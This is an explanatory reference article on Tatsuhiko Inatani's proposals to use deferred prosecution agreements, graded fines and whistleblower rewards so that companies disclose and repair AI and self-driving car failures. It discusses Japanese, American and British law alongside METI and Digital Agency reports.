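# Tatsuhiko Inatani on corporate accountability, deferred prosecution and incentives for AI safety

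## Corporate crime, deferred prosecution and the problem of hidden evidence (to 2019)

Tatsuhiko Inatani is a professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Law who specialises in corporate crime and digital governance. His World Economic Forum profile, *Tatsuhiko Inatani*, also lists him as a member of a working group at Japan's Digital Agency and a study group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

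Inatani's proposal addresses how the law should respond when a company's product, including one run by artificial intelligence (AI), has hurt someone. He argues that if heavy liability is the only response, companies will hide what went wrong. He would reduce the penalty for a company that investigates, discloses and repairs the failure, and reduce it more the earlier and more fully the company does so. His model is the deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), a settlement that American and British prosecutors use in corporate cases. The idea comes from the study of ordinary corporate crime, and he had worked on it for several years before turning to AI.

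### Who answers for a dangerous product

When a product kills or injures someone in Japan, the main criminal charge is professional negligence causing death or injury, under Article 211 of the Penal Code. Negligence requires that the defendant could have foreseen the result and failed in a duty to avoid it, as Inatani notes in his 2024 slides, *実効的な企業制裁制度の必要性とそのあり方について* ("On the need for an effective system of corporate sanctions and its form").

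A Japanese court can convict a company only where the relevant statute has a dual liability provision, a clause that extends the penalty from the employee who committed the offence to the employer. The company can then avoid liability only by proving that it was not negligent in appointing or supervising that employee, according to *Business Crime 2026* (Ohashi, Unemoto and Akahori, 2026). Where such a clause exists, the authorities tend to pursue the company and the employee together. But the Penal Code has no article that directly punishes companies, as Takahashi notes in a survey of Japanese theories of corporate punishment. The survey cites as background the Morinaga milk poisoning of the 1950s, the Kanemi cooking-oil poisoning of 1968, Minamata disease and the Fukuchiyama Line derailment of 2005.

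So a prosecutor who wants a negligence conviction over a faulty car has to charge an individual engineer or manager. Tanaka, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Japan*, a guide to the country's AI law, describe a fairly clear case. A carmaker learns from accident data that its automated driving system caused a crash, finds the defect in an internal review, and ignores it instead of recalling the vehicles. If people are later killed or injured, this could lead to liability under Article 211. Tanaka and colleagues write of the manufacturer's own liability, but because of the gap in the Penal Code, its staff would be the ones prosecuted.

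The driver is often the easiest defendant. In March 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted a man who had become very sleepy just before a motorway crash while using a driver-assistance system. Under the interpretation in METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), the judgment rests on a duty to stop driving, which makes sense only if drivers must control the car whatever the system is doing.

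The carmaker in the recall example knew about the defect. Without that knowledge the charge is much harder to prove, and AI makes such knowledge harder to obtain. Negligence requires a specific result that somebody could have foreseen and prevented. The developer of a probabilistic system may know that it will sometimes produce bad outcomes without knowing which situations will cause them or which design changes would prevent them. METI adds that the effects of people working with semi-autonomous machines are still poorly understood. People pay less attention when a machine helps them, and even trained airport screeners miss dangerous items when those items are rare enough. A design fix that looks sensible today may turn out to be harmful. In METI's other example, pricing algorithms built independently to maximise profit end up charging more than any of them would have charged alone. It is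 hard to say which designer was careless, and blaming one of them would not help the next designer know what precaution to take.

A manufacturer that knows its product's failure rate may have foreseen enough to be negligent, but somebody still has to prove the rate, and the manufacturer holds nearly all the information about how a self-driving car performs. Tanaka and colleagues expect negligence by AI developers to be extremely hard to prove even in civil cases, although Japanese courts have sometimes eased the burden for people injured by products they could not be expected to understand. Prosecutors can search a company's premises, and Inatani accepts that an early search of a domestic firm may work, but he doubts that a search will work after years of organised concealment or when the evidence is abroad. He therefore sees getting evidence as a problem for liability law that comes before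 the question of how to define fault.

### What a deferred prosecution agreement is

Prosecutors use a DPA to get the company to hand over the evidence. The company admits the facts of the offence. It either reports the offence before the authorities find out (self-reporting) or cooperates with their investigation. It also pays a financial sanction, compensates the victims and agrees to reform its structure and compliance system. In bad cases it pays for an independent monitor, an outside expert who checks that the reforms happen. The prosecutor files the charge but suspends the case, then drops the charge if the company keeps its promises for the agreed term or resumes the prosecution if it breaks them. The sanction is smaller the more the company did of its own accord, a reduction lawyers call cooperation credit.

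Sugiura, in *企業不正行為と司法取引* ("Corporate misconduct and plea bargaining"), explains that a British DPA takes effect only if a court approves it, and that the prosecution is then automatically suspended. Sugiura also stresses that the procedure replaces a prosecution without presupposing guilt, since the company admits facts but is not convicted.

Inatani uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to explain why a prosecutor with a good case would agree to defer prosecution. The accounting firm collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice in the aftermath of the Enron scandal, and the conviction badly harmed a great many people who had nothing to do with the crime. In *企業犯罪における刑事司法を通じた構造改革の可能性* ("Potential of Structural Reform of Corporation in Criminal Justice"), his final report on a four-year research project, Inatani (2020) argues that the case changed American thinking. From 2003 onwards,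 American prosecutors moved in stages to a policy of changing companies without destroying them. Andersen's collapse also gave companies a strong reason to sign deferred prosecution agreements.

### Arlen's perverse effect

Sparing innocent employees is a reason for mercy, but an argument about evidence matters more for Inatani's proposal. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen made that argument in 1994, before the American policy existed.

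*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) criticises the rule that a company pays for its employees' offences at work whether or not the company itself was at fault, which is a form of strict liability. The usual defence of the rule is that a high enough fine makes crime unprofitable for the company, which will then police its own staff. Arlen objects that policing has two effects on what the company can expect to pay, one raising the amount and the other lowering it.

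Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate this with a brokerage that records its dealers' phone calls to catch fraud. Some dealers behave better because of the tapes, so the firm is fined for fewer offences. But the tapes also make the authorities more likely to learn of the frauds that still happen, and the firm is liable for every one of them. If the second effect is larger than the first, a firm that cares about money will not record the calls. Raising the fine makes this worse, because monitoring has increased the number of offences the firm expects to be fined for. In Arlen and Kraakman's worked example, no fine of any size makes monitoring worthwhile. This is the perverse effect of liability, which discourages the company from finding or revealing wrongdoing because what it finds will count against it.

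This can happen without the company volunteering anything. American prosecutors can subpoena its records, and it has no right against self-incrimination that would let it withhold them. An employee may report the matter for a reward. When the government pursued the trading firm Princeton Newport, it began with the firm's trading records and later used its internal documents and taped calls.

The firm's incentives get worse once an offence has taken place. Monitoring prevents some future crimes, but investigating or reporting a past crime cannot undo it and increases the firm's expected penalty. Managers may promise to investigate every suspicion, but employees can work out that the firm will have no reason to do so when the time comes. Arlen and Kraakman call this the credibility problem. Because of it, a strict regime can fail to deter employees even when the firm sincerely announces a tough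 policy.

Inatani's version uses a carmaker instead of the brokerage. Evidence that its cars crash too often exposes the manufacturer to liability, reputational damage and loss of the approval it needs to sell the model. The heavier these consequences, the stronger its reason to conceal or destroy the evidence, so the problem comes to light only when it has become very serious.

The argument carries over to AI accidents less easily than this suggests. Arlen and Kraakman wrote about intentional wrongs, which employees hide. They extend their main conclusions to unintentional harm only where the underlying activity is subject to strict liability, whereas Article 211 requires negligence. They also say that the ordinary strict rule is enough where the government can easily detect the misconduct. A car crash is usually easy to detect, but the manufacturer can hide evidence of its cause, such as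 test results, earlier near misses and an engineer's warning. Inatani's use of Arlen is therefore strongest for failures whose cause only the company can establish, and fairly weak for those that an outside investigator could work out from the wreckage.

### A penalty that depends on what the company does next

Arlen and Kraakman considered several solutions. One is to hold the company liable only if it failed in a duty to monitor, investigate and report. That removes the perverse effect, since a company that does its duty pays nothing. But such a company also doesn't pay for the harm its business still causes, so it will do too much of that business, and it has less reason to look for preventive measures that no court would think to require. Another solution is to keep strict liability and bar the authorities from using what the company discovers about itself. They found it hard to believe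 that a firm would report a crime and trust prosecutors to ignore what they now knew.

In most cases they prefer a mixture, which they call composite liability. A company that has monitored properly, investigated and reported what it found pays a residual sanction equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so a harm that is detected half the time carries a sanction of twice the harm. Any other company pays a higher default sanction. The gap between the two sanctions must be large enough that, before any offence, the company does better by monitoring than by not monitoring. It must also be large enough that, after discovering an offence, the company does better by reporting it and paying the lower sanction than by keeping quiet and risking the higher one.

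DPAs try to meet the second test. Leniency alone achieves little, because a discounted penalty gives a company little reason to report wrongdoing if it would probably escape punishment by staying silent. Arlen and Kraakman would also keep a residual sanction for companies that report themselves, since letting them off entirely would give them less reason to prevent the harm. They judged the American sentencing guidelines of 1991, which already cut fines for companies with compliance programmes, to be a flawed version of this approach.

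The scheme requires somebody to judge whether the company's monitoring was good enough, which is difficult where no standard method exists, as will often be the case for AI systems. The theory also assumes that the company acts to maximise its profits. Managers who would lose their jobs over a disclosure may prefer silence even when shareholders would gain from it, and Arlen and Kraakman concede that this may call for separate incentives for individuals, such as rewards for employees who report. Their scheme covers only finding and reporting wrongdoing, so the reforms that a DPA demands and the repairs that Inatani emphasises go beyond it.

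### Inatani's work on the American agreements

Inatani studied the practice through interviews at the US Justice Department and at law firms, and through study meetings with economists and company-law scholars on how to punish companies efficiently, according to his *2016 Fiscal Year Research-status Report*. His *2018 Fiscal Year Research-status Report* says that by 2018 he was comparing American, British and French agreements, and asking German colleagues whether something similar could fit the German tradition that has dominated Japanese criminal law. He published the results in a still unfinished series in the Kyoto law review *Hōgaku Ronsō*, with six instalments between 2017 and 2019, and in a short 2018 article in *Keijihō Jānaru*. The article covers American DPAs and non-prosecution agreements; under the latter, the prosecutor files no charge.

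In his 2018 writing, Inatani drew on American law and economics mainly to explain why companies should be liable. His 2020 report cites the fourth instalment of the series for the view, standard in that literature, that corporate crime is an agency problem: employees have their own interests, and liability gives the company a reason to control them. The report does not trace this view to Arlen's 1994 article, which the 2024 slides cite by name. Like Arlen, Inatani is concerned in the report with what a penalty leads a company to do.

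This position was unusual in Japan. Iwao's *Corporate Crime in Japan* (2022) describes an academic consensus in favour of deterring individuals. Ryōsuke Higuchi had argued in 2009 that if the facts came out and every guilty employee faced conviction, punishing the company as well would have no separate purpose. Inatani thought this was backwards, because corporate liability is needed to find out who the guilty employees are. He seems right, but only if the company gains by identifying them. On Arlen's reasoning, a company facing a fixed fine may well prefer not to find out who they are.

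Inatani acknowledged that importing the American system would raise problems. In the modern tradition of criminal law, courts can impose only penalties that a statute has laid down in advance. The burdens in a DPA are negotiated, differ from company to company and take effect without a court applying the law in the usual way. Oversight must therefore focus on the prosecutor's powers and on the company's powers over its own staff while it investigates them. He also accepted that, in economic terms, if the aim is to get the most social benefit out of business, the best number of corporate offences is not zero, because preventing the last few would sacrifice too much useful production. He concluded that neither retribution nor ordinary deterrence can easily justify a system of this kind.

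DPAs also faced a more practical obstacle in Japan, because a DPA suspends a charge against a company and companies cannot be charged with negligent injury under the Penal Code. Inatani argued more broadly that Japanese law gave companies too little incentive to cooperate in cases other than the bribery of foreign officials, even with the new agreement system (Japan's form of plea bargaining).

The project began as a study of corporate crime in general. As it went on, Inatani came to think that the same rules could control the dangers of AI and other new technologies. He joined a publicly funded research project on the question, with self-driving cars as a leading example.

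## Inatani's design for AI and self-driving cars (2020 to 2024)

Inatani presented a full version of his scheme for AI to a METI study group on 27 August 2020. METI's agenda for that day (2020) lists the slides as his. The group was working on how to govern "Society 5.0", the government's name for a society in which AI and networked machines act directly on the physical world. In its first report, a month earlier, it had favoured co-regulation, in which the state sets goals and companies work out much of how to meet them.

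Inatani supported co-regulation because companies know more about new technology than regulators do, but he worried that companies would exploit the arrangement. According to METI's minutes of the meeting (2020), he argued that existing law gave the state too little leverage to get sincere cooperation, so regulation would be too strict or too lax. He wanted companies to manage their own risks while the state kept control through liability rules.

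### The package of 2020

In his slides, Inatani bases his design on strict liability, which gives the company a reason to compare the expected harm with the cost of reducing it. Under a negligence rule, a court has to choose the precautions, and courts tend to choose badly when the technology changes quickly. Inatani wanted the strict liability to be criminal as well as civil, with administrative sanctions in addition.

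But a company cannot price a danger that nobody could have calculated. Inatani calls such a danger an "uncertainty" and uses "risk" for harm whose likelihood the company can estimate. Under his design, a company seeking certification for a product would identify and declare its risks in advance. If an accident then falls within the declared risks, and the company reports and explains it, the company pays damages and the criminal case ends. If the accident resulted from an uncertainty, the company owes no damages. A public scheme compensates the victims, an expert committee investigates, and prosecutors negotiate improvements with the company and check that it makes them. Regulators share what they learn, so that the same kind of accident counts as a risk next time.

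The DPA is used in the negotiation, where the company earns credit for cooperating under published charging guidelines that give the bargaining a fixed structure. Inatani involved prosecutors or another outside body because a regulator that works closely with an industry may come to serve that industry's interests. Penalties increase as the company becomes less forthcoming, from civil payments to compulsory reform and finally to a conviction and loss of certification.

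He also proposed whistleblower rewards, which make companies more likely to be caught hiding something, and lawyer-client privilege, which lets companies keep confidential exchanges with their lawyers from the authorities. Inatani gives no argument for the privilege, but the usual one is that a company will investigate itself more readily if it can talk frankly to its lawyers. The privilege is somewhat at odds with a scheme for getting information out of companies, and it probably helps only if a company must still hand over the underlying facts to earn its credit.

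At the meeting, someone asked how to tell a risk from an uncertainty and who would pay the victims. Inatani replied that the distinction had to start from the company's own declaration, since companies would otherwise be less willing to cooperate. He expected it to become clearer as the system ran. He doubted that ordinary insurance could cover uncertainties, because nobody can calculate them. He said taxpayers might each bear a small share of the cost, as with social security, and victims might get a lump sum first and sue later if they were dissatisfied.

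Under this scheme, a company may do better by not looking very hard for dangers, because it owes damages for the risks it declared and nothing for dangers that nobody could have known about. In his later versions, Inatani requires the company to prove that it looked.

### Proof of proper risk management

He added this condition in slides for the Cabinet Office dated 8 April 2021. Inatani (2021), in *刑事法 ver. 2.0* ("Criminal law ver. 2.0"), applied the scheme to people who interfere with self-driving systems. He would make unauthorised interference with such infrastructure a crime in itself. He also wanted the provider to defend its system, an expense that a careless competitor can avoid. The provider would have to disclose how it manages the danger, obtain certification, and report to the ministry regularly and whenever it notices interference.

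The provider would be strictly liable in civil and criminal law for serious harm caused by somebody else's interference. A DPA would reduce or remove that liability if the provider proved its risk management was sound, handed over the necessary information and promised measures in response. Inatani reserved the harshest sanctions, including exclusion from the market, for companies that fail to account for themselves. He hoped this would make companies classify accidents honestly.

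In August 2022, METI's Study Group on New Governance Models in Society5.0 adopted much of this design in the third of its *Governance Innovation* reports. The group complained that under existing law a company's safest course is to follow the written rules and do no further risk management. It suggested strict liability, softened by "a sanctioning system similar to a Deferred Prosecution Agreement". The steps after an accident closely match Inatani's 2020 flowchart, and a company that refused to cooperate would face substantial fines and loss of certification. The group does not credit him there, but he was a member, and the resemblance is hard to explain otherwise. It offered the scheme only as one potential mechanism, so the proposal was still some way from government policy.

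### An open request for a DPA

Self-driving cars gave Inatani a concrete case. In November 2023, Prime Minister Kishida asked for faster work on rules for them. In December, the government set up the Subworking Group on Social Rules for Self-Driving Cars in the AI Era, which was run by the Digital Agency and reported in May 2024. Inatani openly asked for a DPA system in his written opinion for the group's first meeting in January 2024.

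Inatani proposed strict sanctions for a company that supplies cars below the required safety performance, lies to get certification, or obstructs a safety investigation. The ministry in charge would defer the case on the usual DPA terms and also require the company to repair the product. A company that broke its promises would face a large payment and lose its certification. A whistleblower would get part of the money, as in the United States, where he puts the share at 10 to 30 per cent. Because these sanctions would be new and aimed at companies, they would avoid the gap in the Penal Code.

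Inatani would give individual engineers more protection from criminal liability than they have now. He relies on "permitted risk", a doctrine under which a dangerous act is not criminal if its benefits to society justify the danger. An engineer whose system met the performance standard would not be guilty of negligence. Inatani thinks recall cover-ups and faked quality data usually come more from a company's culture and weak controls than from one malicious employee, so he wants a remedy that can change the company.

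On the civil side, the manufacturer would compensate victims without proof of fault or a defect. Inatani considered defining a defect as a failure to meet the performance standard, but even experts may struggle to tell whether a car meets it, and a company that does has little reason to exceed it. The manufacturer would be exempt if it proved that it had searched properly for risks and could not have found the one that caused the harm. Without this exemption, he argued, companies would spend too much on the search and release useful cars late. The manufacturer would pay the victim before the exemption was decided, then recover the money from a public scheme if an expert committee accepted its case.

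Inatani also asked for a single agency to oversee AI safety. He expected most of the programme to take two or three years. He thought severe sanctions for obstructing accident investigations could come sooner and later develop into a DPA system.

### The five-step scale

The Digital Agency's agenda (2024) lists a further submission from Inatani for the group's fifth meeting, on 26 April 2024. By then the group was moving towards defining both defects and negligence by reference to safety standards, which regulators would update after accidents. In his slides, Inatani takes this approach as given and no longer argues for strict liability. That makes evidence more important. An insurer that has paid a victim may not try to recover the money from the manufacturer if gathering the proof would cost more than the claim is worth.

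To get the evidence out, Inatani would grade fines and other administrative penalties by how the company behaved, from lightest to heaviest:

1. The company finds a problem and reports it without concealing it.
2. The company conceals the problem for a short time and then reports it.
3. The company conceals the problem for a long time and then reports it.
4. The company neglects the problem for a long time, gets caught and then cooperates.
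5. The company neglects the problem for a long time, gets caught and still refuses to cooperate.

He cites the US Justice Department's manual for prosecutors as an example of such grading, but gives no amounts for the steps. The scale also doesn't cover a company that the authorities catch before it has decided what to do, which could easily happen after a crash.

Inatani adds that, at a minimum, investigating and reporting must cost the company less than the penalty for reporting late. Meeting this condition does not guarantee his broader aim of making early repair far more profitable than concealment, because a company that hides a problem may never pay the penalty.

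The following example is this reference's own, with invented figures. A carmaker suspects a fault. The penalty is ¥10 billion, the chance of discovery is 20%, and an investigation costs ¥0.5 billion. Hiding the fault costs ¥2 billion on average (20% of the penalty), while investigating and reporting it costs ¥10.5 billion (the penalty plus the investigation). The table shows how the comparison changes with the rules.

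| Penalty | Reduction for reporting | Compensation owed to victims | Chance of discovery | Average cost of hiding | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¥10bn | none | not counted | 20% | ¥2bn | ¥10.5bn |
| ¥20bn | none | not counted | 20% | ¥4bn | ¥20.5bn |
| ¥10bn | 90% | not counted | 20% | ¥2bn | ¥1.5bn |
| ¥10bn | 90% | ¥3bn | 20% | ¥2.6bn | ¥4.5bn |
| ¥30bn | 90% | ¥3bn | 20% | ¥6.6bn | ¥6.5bn |
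| ¥10bn | 90% | ¥3bn | 50% | ¥6.5bn | ¥4.5bn |

Doubling the penalty without giving credit for reporting has the perverse effect of increasing the cost advantage of hiding from ¥8.5 billion to ¥16.5 billion. A 90% reduction makes reporting cheaper than hiding, but a reduction below 85% would not.

Compensating victims undoes this result. A carmaker that reports pays the victims in full, while one that hides pays them only if it gets caught. The law cannot fairly discount what victims receive, so it has to make concealment more expensive. One way is to raise the penalty to about ¥30 billion. Heavy fines help here because the discount is already in place. The other way is to raise the chance of discovery, which is the argument for whistleblower rewards. If that chance is 50%, the original ¥10 billion penalty is enough.

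### Reputation and the Japanese market

A company that reports a fault may also lose customers. Inatani says this is because the public cannot tell how seriously the company is tackling the problem and doubts that a single punishment will change a bad corporate culture. He argues that the US Justice Department limits the damage by publishing the agreement and in effect vouching for the company's recovery. For serious cases in Japan, such as organised concealment, he proposes that the company submit a reform plan, hire an independent monitor and make both public. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence in the slides that customers respond this way, and it depends on their trusting the agency that vouches for the company.

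Foreign companies raise a different problem because their evidence may be abroad. Inatani says American DPAs work on foreign companies because those companies do not want to leave the American market. He hopes that few would give up Japan's market entirely, and that other countries would adopt similar rules and enforce them jointly. The threat of losing Japan's market is stronger against a company that already sells many cars there than against one still deciding whether to enter.

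His closing proposal combines these ideas so that Japan could have the incentives of a DPA without enacting one. An agency would impose administrative fines, high by international standards, for putting defective cars on the market and for hiding, destroying or faking safety information. It would adjust the fines openly according to how the company responded, and in bad cases order a reform plan or a monitor. Whistleblowers would get protection and sometimes money. No prosecutor would file or suspend a charge. This proposal is more modest than the one he made in January, and probably easier to adopt.

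### What the Digital Agency's group adopted

Other members doubted that self-driving cars needed special treatment. According to the Digital Agency's minutes of the fifth meeting (2024), Hatano, who gave the industry's view, pointed out that amendments in 2020 had required automated driving systems to record their operation. Investigators therefore already had better evidence than for ordinary products, and he thought any reform of the rules on proof should cover products in general. A Honda engineer had just described the recorder in the company's Legend, which stores when the system was running, when it prompted the driver to take over, and the time and place. Such a recorder provides good evidence of what the car did but much poorer evidence of what the manufacturer knew beforehand.

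Inatani replied that software makes cheating harder to detect, as the Volkswagen case had shown. He added that technology companies behave more aggressively than traditional manufacturers and that a fault in a networked car could spread widely.

Another member, who had litigated medical negligence cases, thought a plain duty to disclose might be enough. Some twenty years earlier, hospitals had refused to hand over patients' charts, but after penalties and other measures, none still refused. But an outsider may not know that an engineer's warning exists, whereas everyone knows that hospitals keep charts. Ochiai, a lawyer, thought a duty to cooperate with investigators would probably be enough for today's Japanese carmakers, but not for some foreign companies. He understood that one operator had not paid a small penalty for failing to register under telecommunications law.

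Harada, who spoke on administrative law, suggested another way to weaken the motive to hide. Manufacturers, users and government would all pay into a compensation fund. Investigators' findings about a crash would not decide who paid for it, and would only adjust the general shares for the following year. This would remove much of the reason to conceal the cause of a particular accident. However, a manufacturer's contribution would also depend on its safety rating, so it would still have a reason to hide problems from the people who rate it. Harada thought the plan unlikely to happen.

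The chair, Kozuka, said that sanctions might have to wait for the medium or long term. In its final report of 31 May 2024, the Subworking Group recorded graded fines, designed with American DPAs in mind, as a member's opinion. It then pointed to the transport ministry's existing powers. Since a 2017 amendment, the ministry has been able to revoke an approval that a company obtained by fraud, even if the cars turn out to meet the standard, which stops production and sale of the model. The group mentions no reduced penalty for a company that confesses, so on Inatani's reasoning this power, used alone, gives companies another reason to stay silent.

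The group also noted that DPAs had let American prosecutors resolve many corporate crimes they could not reach before, but that some companies had offended again, Japanese prosecutors work differently, and victims might not accept the system. Matsunaga, who lost his wife and daughter in a 2019 crash and represented bereaved families, had backed up the last point to some extent at the fifth meeting. He strongly supported self-driving cars, but said the public would not accept a rule that spared engineers and manufacturers all criminal punishment for building cars that break traffic law.

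Inatani had more success on accident investigation. The existing accident committee relies on voluntary cooperation, and in its one completed inquiry it could not interview everyone involved. The group called for work on a duty to cooperate with investigators and, later, on an independent investigation body. It also wanted companies to share information about near misses, and regulators to keep updating the safety standards. The Digital Agency set out the goal of an independent body with legal powers in its August 2024 summary, *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方について* ("On social rules for self-driving cars in the AI era").

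The Digital Agency's secretariat summarised Inatani's graded fines as something to consider in future. Its draft of 13 priority measures, from a week before the final report, included none of his incentives for companies, whether these fines, a DPA or whistleblower rewards. It also left out strict liability for manufacturers and a single AI safety agency, instead dividing the work among five ministries and agencies.

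The group wanted to keep accident investigation separate from the pursuit of blame, which should make companies more willing to talk. But the police would investigate the same crash at the same time, and the group left how the two inquiries would relate for later study. Until the government settles that, a manufacturer that speaks freely to safety investigators may still help build a case against its own staff. Some members warned that a duty to cooperate would not necessarily produce the information, and that very strong powers might discourage development. They suggested looking at ways to encourage companies to come forward voluntarily.

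## The 2025 government report and the American and British record

METI's September 2025 report, the fourth in the *Governance Innovation* series, sets out a theory of why a company deserves blame after an AI accident. Section 4.4 presents the DPA as one possible way to apply that theory. METI attributes the argument for DPAs to members of its study group. Two footnotes in the section cite Inatani's articles and much of the reasoning resembles his, but the wording is the group's, and METI did not adopt the DPA as policy.

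### Blame for failing to answer

METI starts with the example of a car that breaks down on a motorway and causes a traffic jam. If the fault came from the factory, nobody would blame the owner, though who should pay for the damage is a separate question. If the owner asks the manufacturer why the car was defective and the manufacturer explains, the manufacturer is meeting a duty that METI, following the legal philosopher Hirohide Takikawa, calls answerability (*ōtō sekinin*). This is the duty to explain one's conduct when asked and to correct it when the explanation fails.

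Criminal law has usually blamed people for carelessness that caused harm. METI thinks this made sense when people used simple machines fairly independently of one another, because a careful person could expect to avoid accidents. When many AI systems and people interact, everyone may be careful and still contribute to an accident. Excusing companies for that reason would favor those that spend little on safety, but judging them with hindsight would frighten developers and could leave the underlying problem in place. METI therefore suggests blaming and punishing companies that fail to account for a risk and learn from it.

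One worry is that having to answer for an accident afterwards would give a company too little reason to take care beforehand, because it could be reckless at first and then respond in an exemplary way. METI addresses this mainly through civil law, with strict liability and an exemption for undiscoverable risks, much as Inatani had proposed in January 2024. A company could not earn the exemption by behaving well after the accident.

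Under the exemption, a company that knew about a fault could cheat by filing false information to look like one that had searched and found nothing. METI mainly intends the DPA to deal with this problem. To have its criminal liability reduced or removed, the company would have to explain whether the accident fell within the risks it had planned for and hand over the information needed to check. It would also have to cooperate with expert investigators and take new measures if the old ones did not cover what happened. A company that lied would face criminal punishment for failing to answer.

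This seems a better reason for using criminal law than a general wish to punish accidents, because civil damages alone don't punish a company for lying about what it knew. Prosecution still depends on somebody discovering the lie.

### Why the bargain needs the rest of the system

According to the group, American companies sign DPAs because of legal pressure, not out of goodwill. Broad criminal laws make it easy for prosecutors to prove corporate crimes, and criminal procedure makes it hard for a company to defend itself. Fines can be enormous. In banking, pharmaceuticals and some other regulated industries, a convicted company can also have its business suspended or be excluded from government contracts.

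Lawyer-client privilege, whistleblower rewards and a published manual on charging decisions make it easier for a company to cooperate or harder for it to do nothing. All three have counterparts in Inatani's 2020 package. The group warned that Japan could not expect good results from copying only the visible part, the bargain between company and prosecutor. METI cites a 2022 article by Inatani for this warning.

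The group also saw practical advantages for prosecutors. Evidence about a global company may be in cloud accounts and on employees' private phones around the world. Under the American manual, a company gets credit for preserving and collecting this material itself, so it does much of the investigation. METI cites later work by Arlen suggesting that this has changed the basis of American corporate liability. In theory a company is still strictly liable for its employees' crimes, but in practice its punishment increasingly depends on whether it met the manual's criteria.

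### American policy in 2026

The manual's terms have become more generous to companies that come forward. On 10 March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice adopted one policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which it announced in *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*. If a company voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and promptly fixes the cause, prosecutors will decline to charge it unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. These include severe harm and repeat offending, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

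A company that narrowly misses these conditions gets a non-prosecution agreement. Its penalty is reduced by 50 to 75 per cent, according to the National Law Review, whereas the 2025 version of the policy fixed the reduction at 75 per cent. According to LexBlog, DPAs fall into the remaining category, alongside guilty pleas, so they are now an option for American companies that do not qualify for more lenient treatment.

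That fits Inatani's idea of rewarding early disclosure, but perhaps goes further than Arlen and Kraakman would like, since they wanted to keep a residual sanction even for companies that report themselves. When American prosecutors decline to charge a company, they sometimes make it give up its profits from the offence, but those profits may be much smaller than the harm. A carmaker that saves a little money on testing could cause deaths for which the damages far exceed the savings. The exception for severe harm limits this problem, but it also makes the reward least certain in the cases that matter most for safety.

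Two details of the policy are useful for Inatani's purposes. According to the National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026), a company can still avoid charges after a whistleblower has gone to the department first, if it reports within a 120-day window. The company therefore still has an incentive to confess after an employee has talked. The policy also accepts some disclosures that a company made first to another regulator. A carmaker would normally report a crash to the safety regulator before anyone considered prosecution, and without such a rule it might lose credit for the disclosure.

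The department has also started to look at how companies control AI. Its guidance on evaluating compliance programmes, revised in September 2024, tells prosecutors to ask how a company assesses the risks of the AI it uses in its business and compliance work, who is accountable for the technology, whether the company checks that it works as intended, and how quickly the company can detect and correct decisions that conflict with its values. These questions come close to what Inatani wants a company to prove. But prosecutors use them to decide how to treat a company already under investigation for a crime, and having poor AI controls is not in itself an offence.

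### The British route

British law traditionally held a company guilty only if someone senior enough to represent its "directing mind" was guilty, a narrower rule than the American one. METI notes that this gave senior managers a reason to stay away from compliance work. Parliament responded with failure-to-prevent offences, which make a company liable for certain crimes by its associates unless it had proper preventive procedures. It began with bribery in 2010 and added tax evasion in 2017 and fraud in 2023.

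Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a British judge can approve a DPA only after finding that it is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. American judges have much less control over DPAs.

METI suggests that Britain may already have the laws needed for a system like the one in its report. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the authorities can require self-driving companies to provide information. The 2023 legislation covers fraud by failing to disclose information that one has a legal duty to disclose. METI reasons that a company could therefore be liable for failing to prevent fraud if its staff withheld safety information, and that a DPA could then encourage the company to cooperate.

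The statutes only partly support this. Under the Fraud Act 2006, withholding information is fraud only if the person acts dishonestly and intends to gain money or property or expose someone else to losing it. The 2023 offence applies only to large organisations, and the employee must generally have meant to benefit the company or its clients. An employee who hides crash data so the company can keep selling its cars might well meet these conditions, but one who leaves out an engineer's warning because of embarrassment or bad record-keeping probably would not.

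The Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence to withhold or falsify safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt. These offences fit the problem more directly than fraud does. But a British prosecutor can offer a DPA only for crimes on a statutory list, which are mostly economic and include failure to prevent fraud but not corporate manslaughter. METI's route might let a prosecutor negotiate a DPA over hidden safety data, but not over a charge of causing a death.

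### Fines and reoffending

METI gives little evidence that DPAs work. In a footnote, it cites data from the law firm Gibson Dunn showing that total penalties for corporate crime have generally risen since 2003, and takes this as a sign that enforcement has become more effective. But total penalties can rise because prosecutors catch more offenders, because they seek larger penalties for the same offence, or because companies commit more crimes, so the trend doesn't show that wrongdoing has fallen.

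The trend has also reversed. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports total recoveries of $4.4 billion in 2025, down from about $8.5 billion in 2024, and a decline since 2022. DPAs and non-prosecution agreements brought in about $1.3 billion of the 2025 total. It would also be too quick to conclude from this decline that enforcement has become less effective, as METI's reasoning would imply. Complicated investigations always slow down when a new administration arrives, and a policy of forgiving companies that confess should itself reduce the total.

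The number of companies that come forward is more relevant. Gibson Dunn counted 74 published corporate resolutions in 2025, including guilty pleas, only six of which cited voluntary disclosure. This is discouraging for a policy meant to encourage companies to report themselves. The count leaves out cases that prosecutors dropped without an announcement, and most of the six companies probably came forward under earlier rules, so it is weak evidence about the 2026 policy. But after two decades of offering credit, the department still seems to learn of most of its published cases in other ways.

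Reoffending is hard to measure. In October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that, according to the department's own records, between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had settled with the department before. This figure does not give the share of companies that reoffend after a DPA, because it leaves out companies that stayed honest and those that reoffended without being caught. Size also makes companies hard to compare, since very large ones have more employees who might break the law.

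Judging whether DPAs reduce crime would require comparing companies that received them with similar companies that prosecutors convicted or left alone. But prosecutors choose who gets an agreement partly by how much the company has already reformed, so the groups differ from the start. The available figures therefore can't show whether DPAs prevent more crime than convictions would, though they give some reason to doubt that the promise of credit is enough to make most companies confess.

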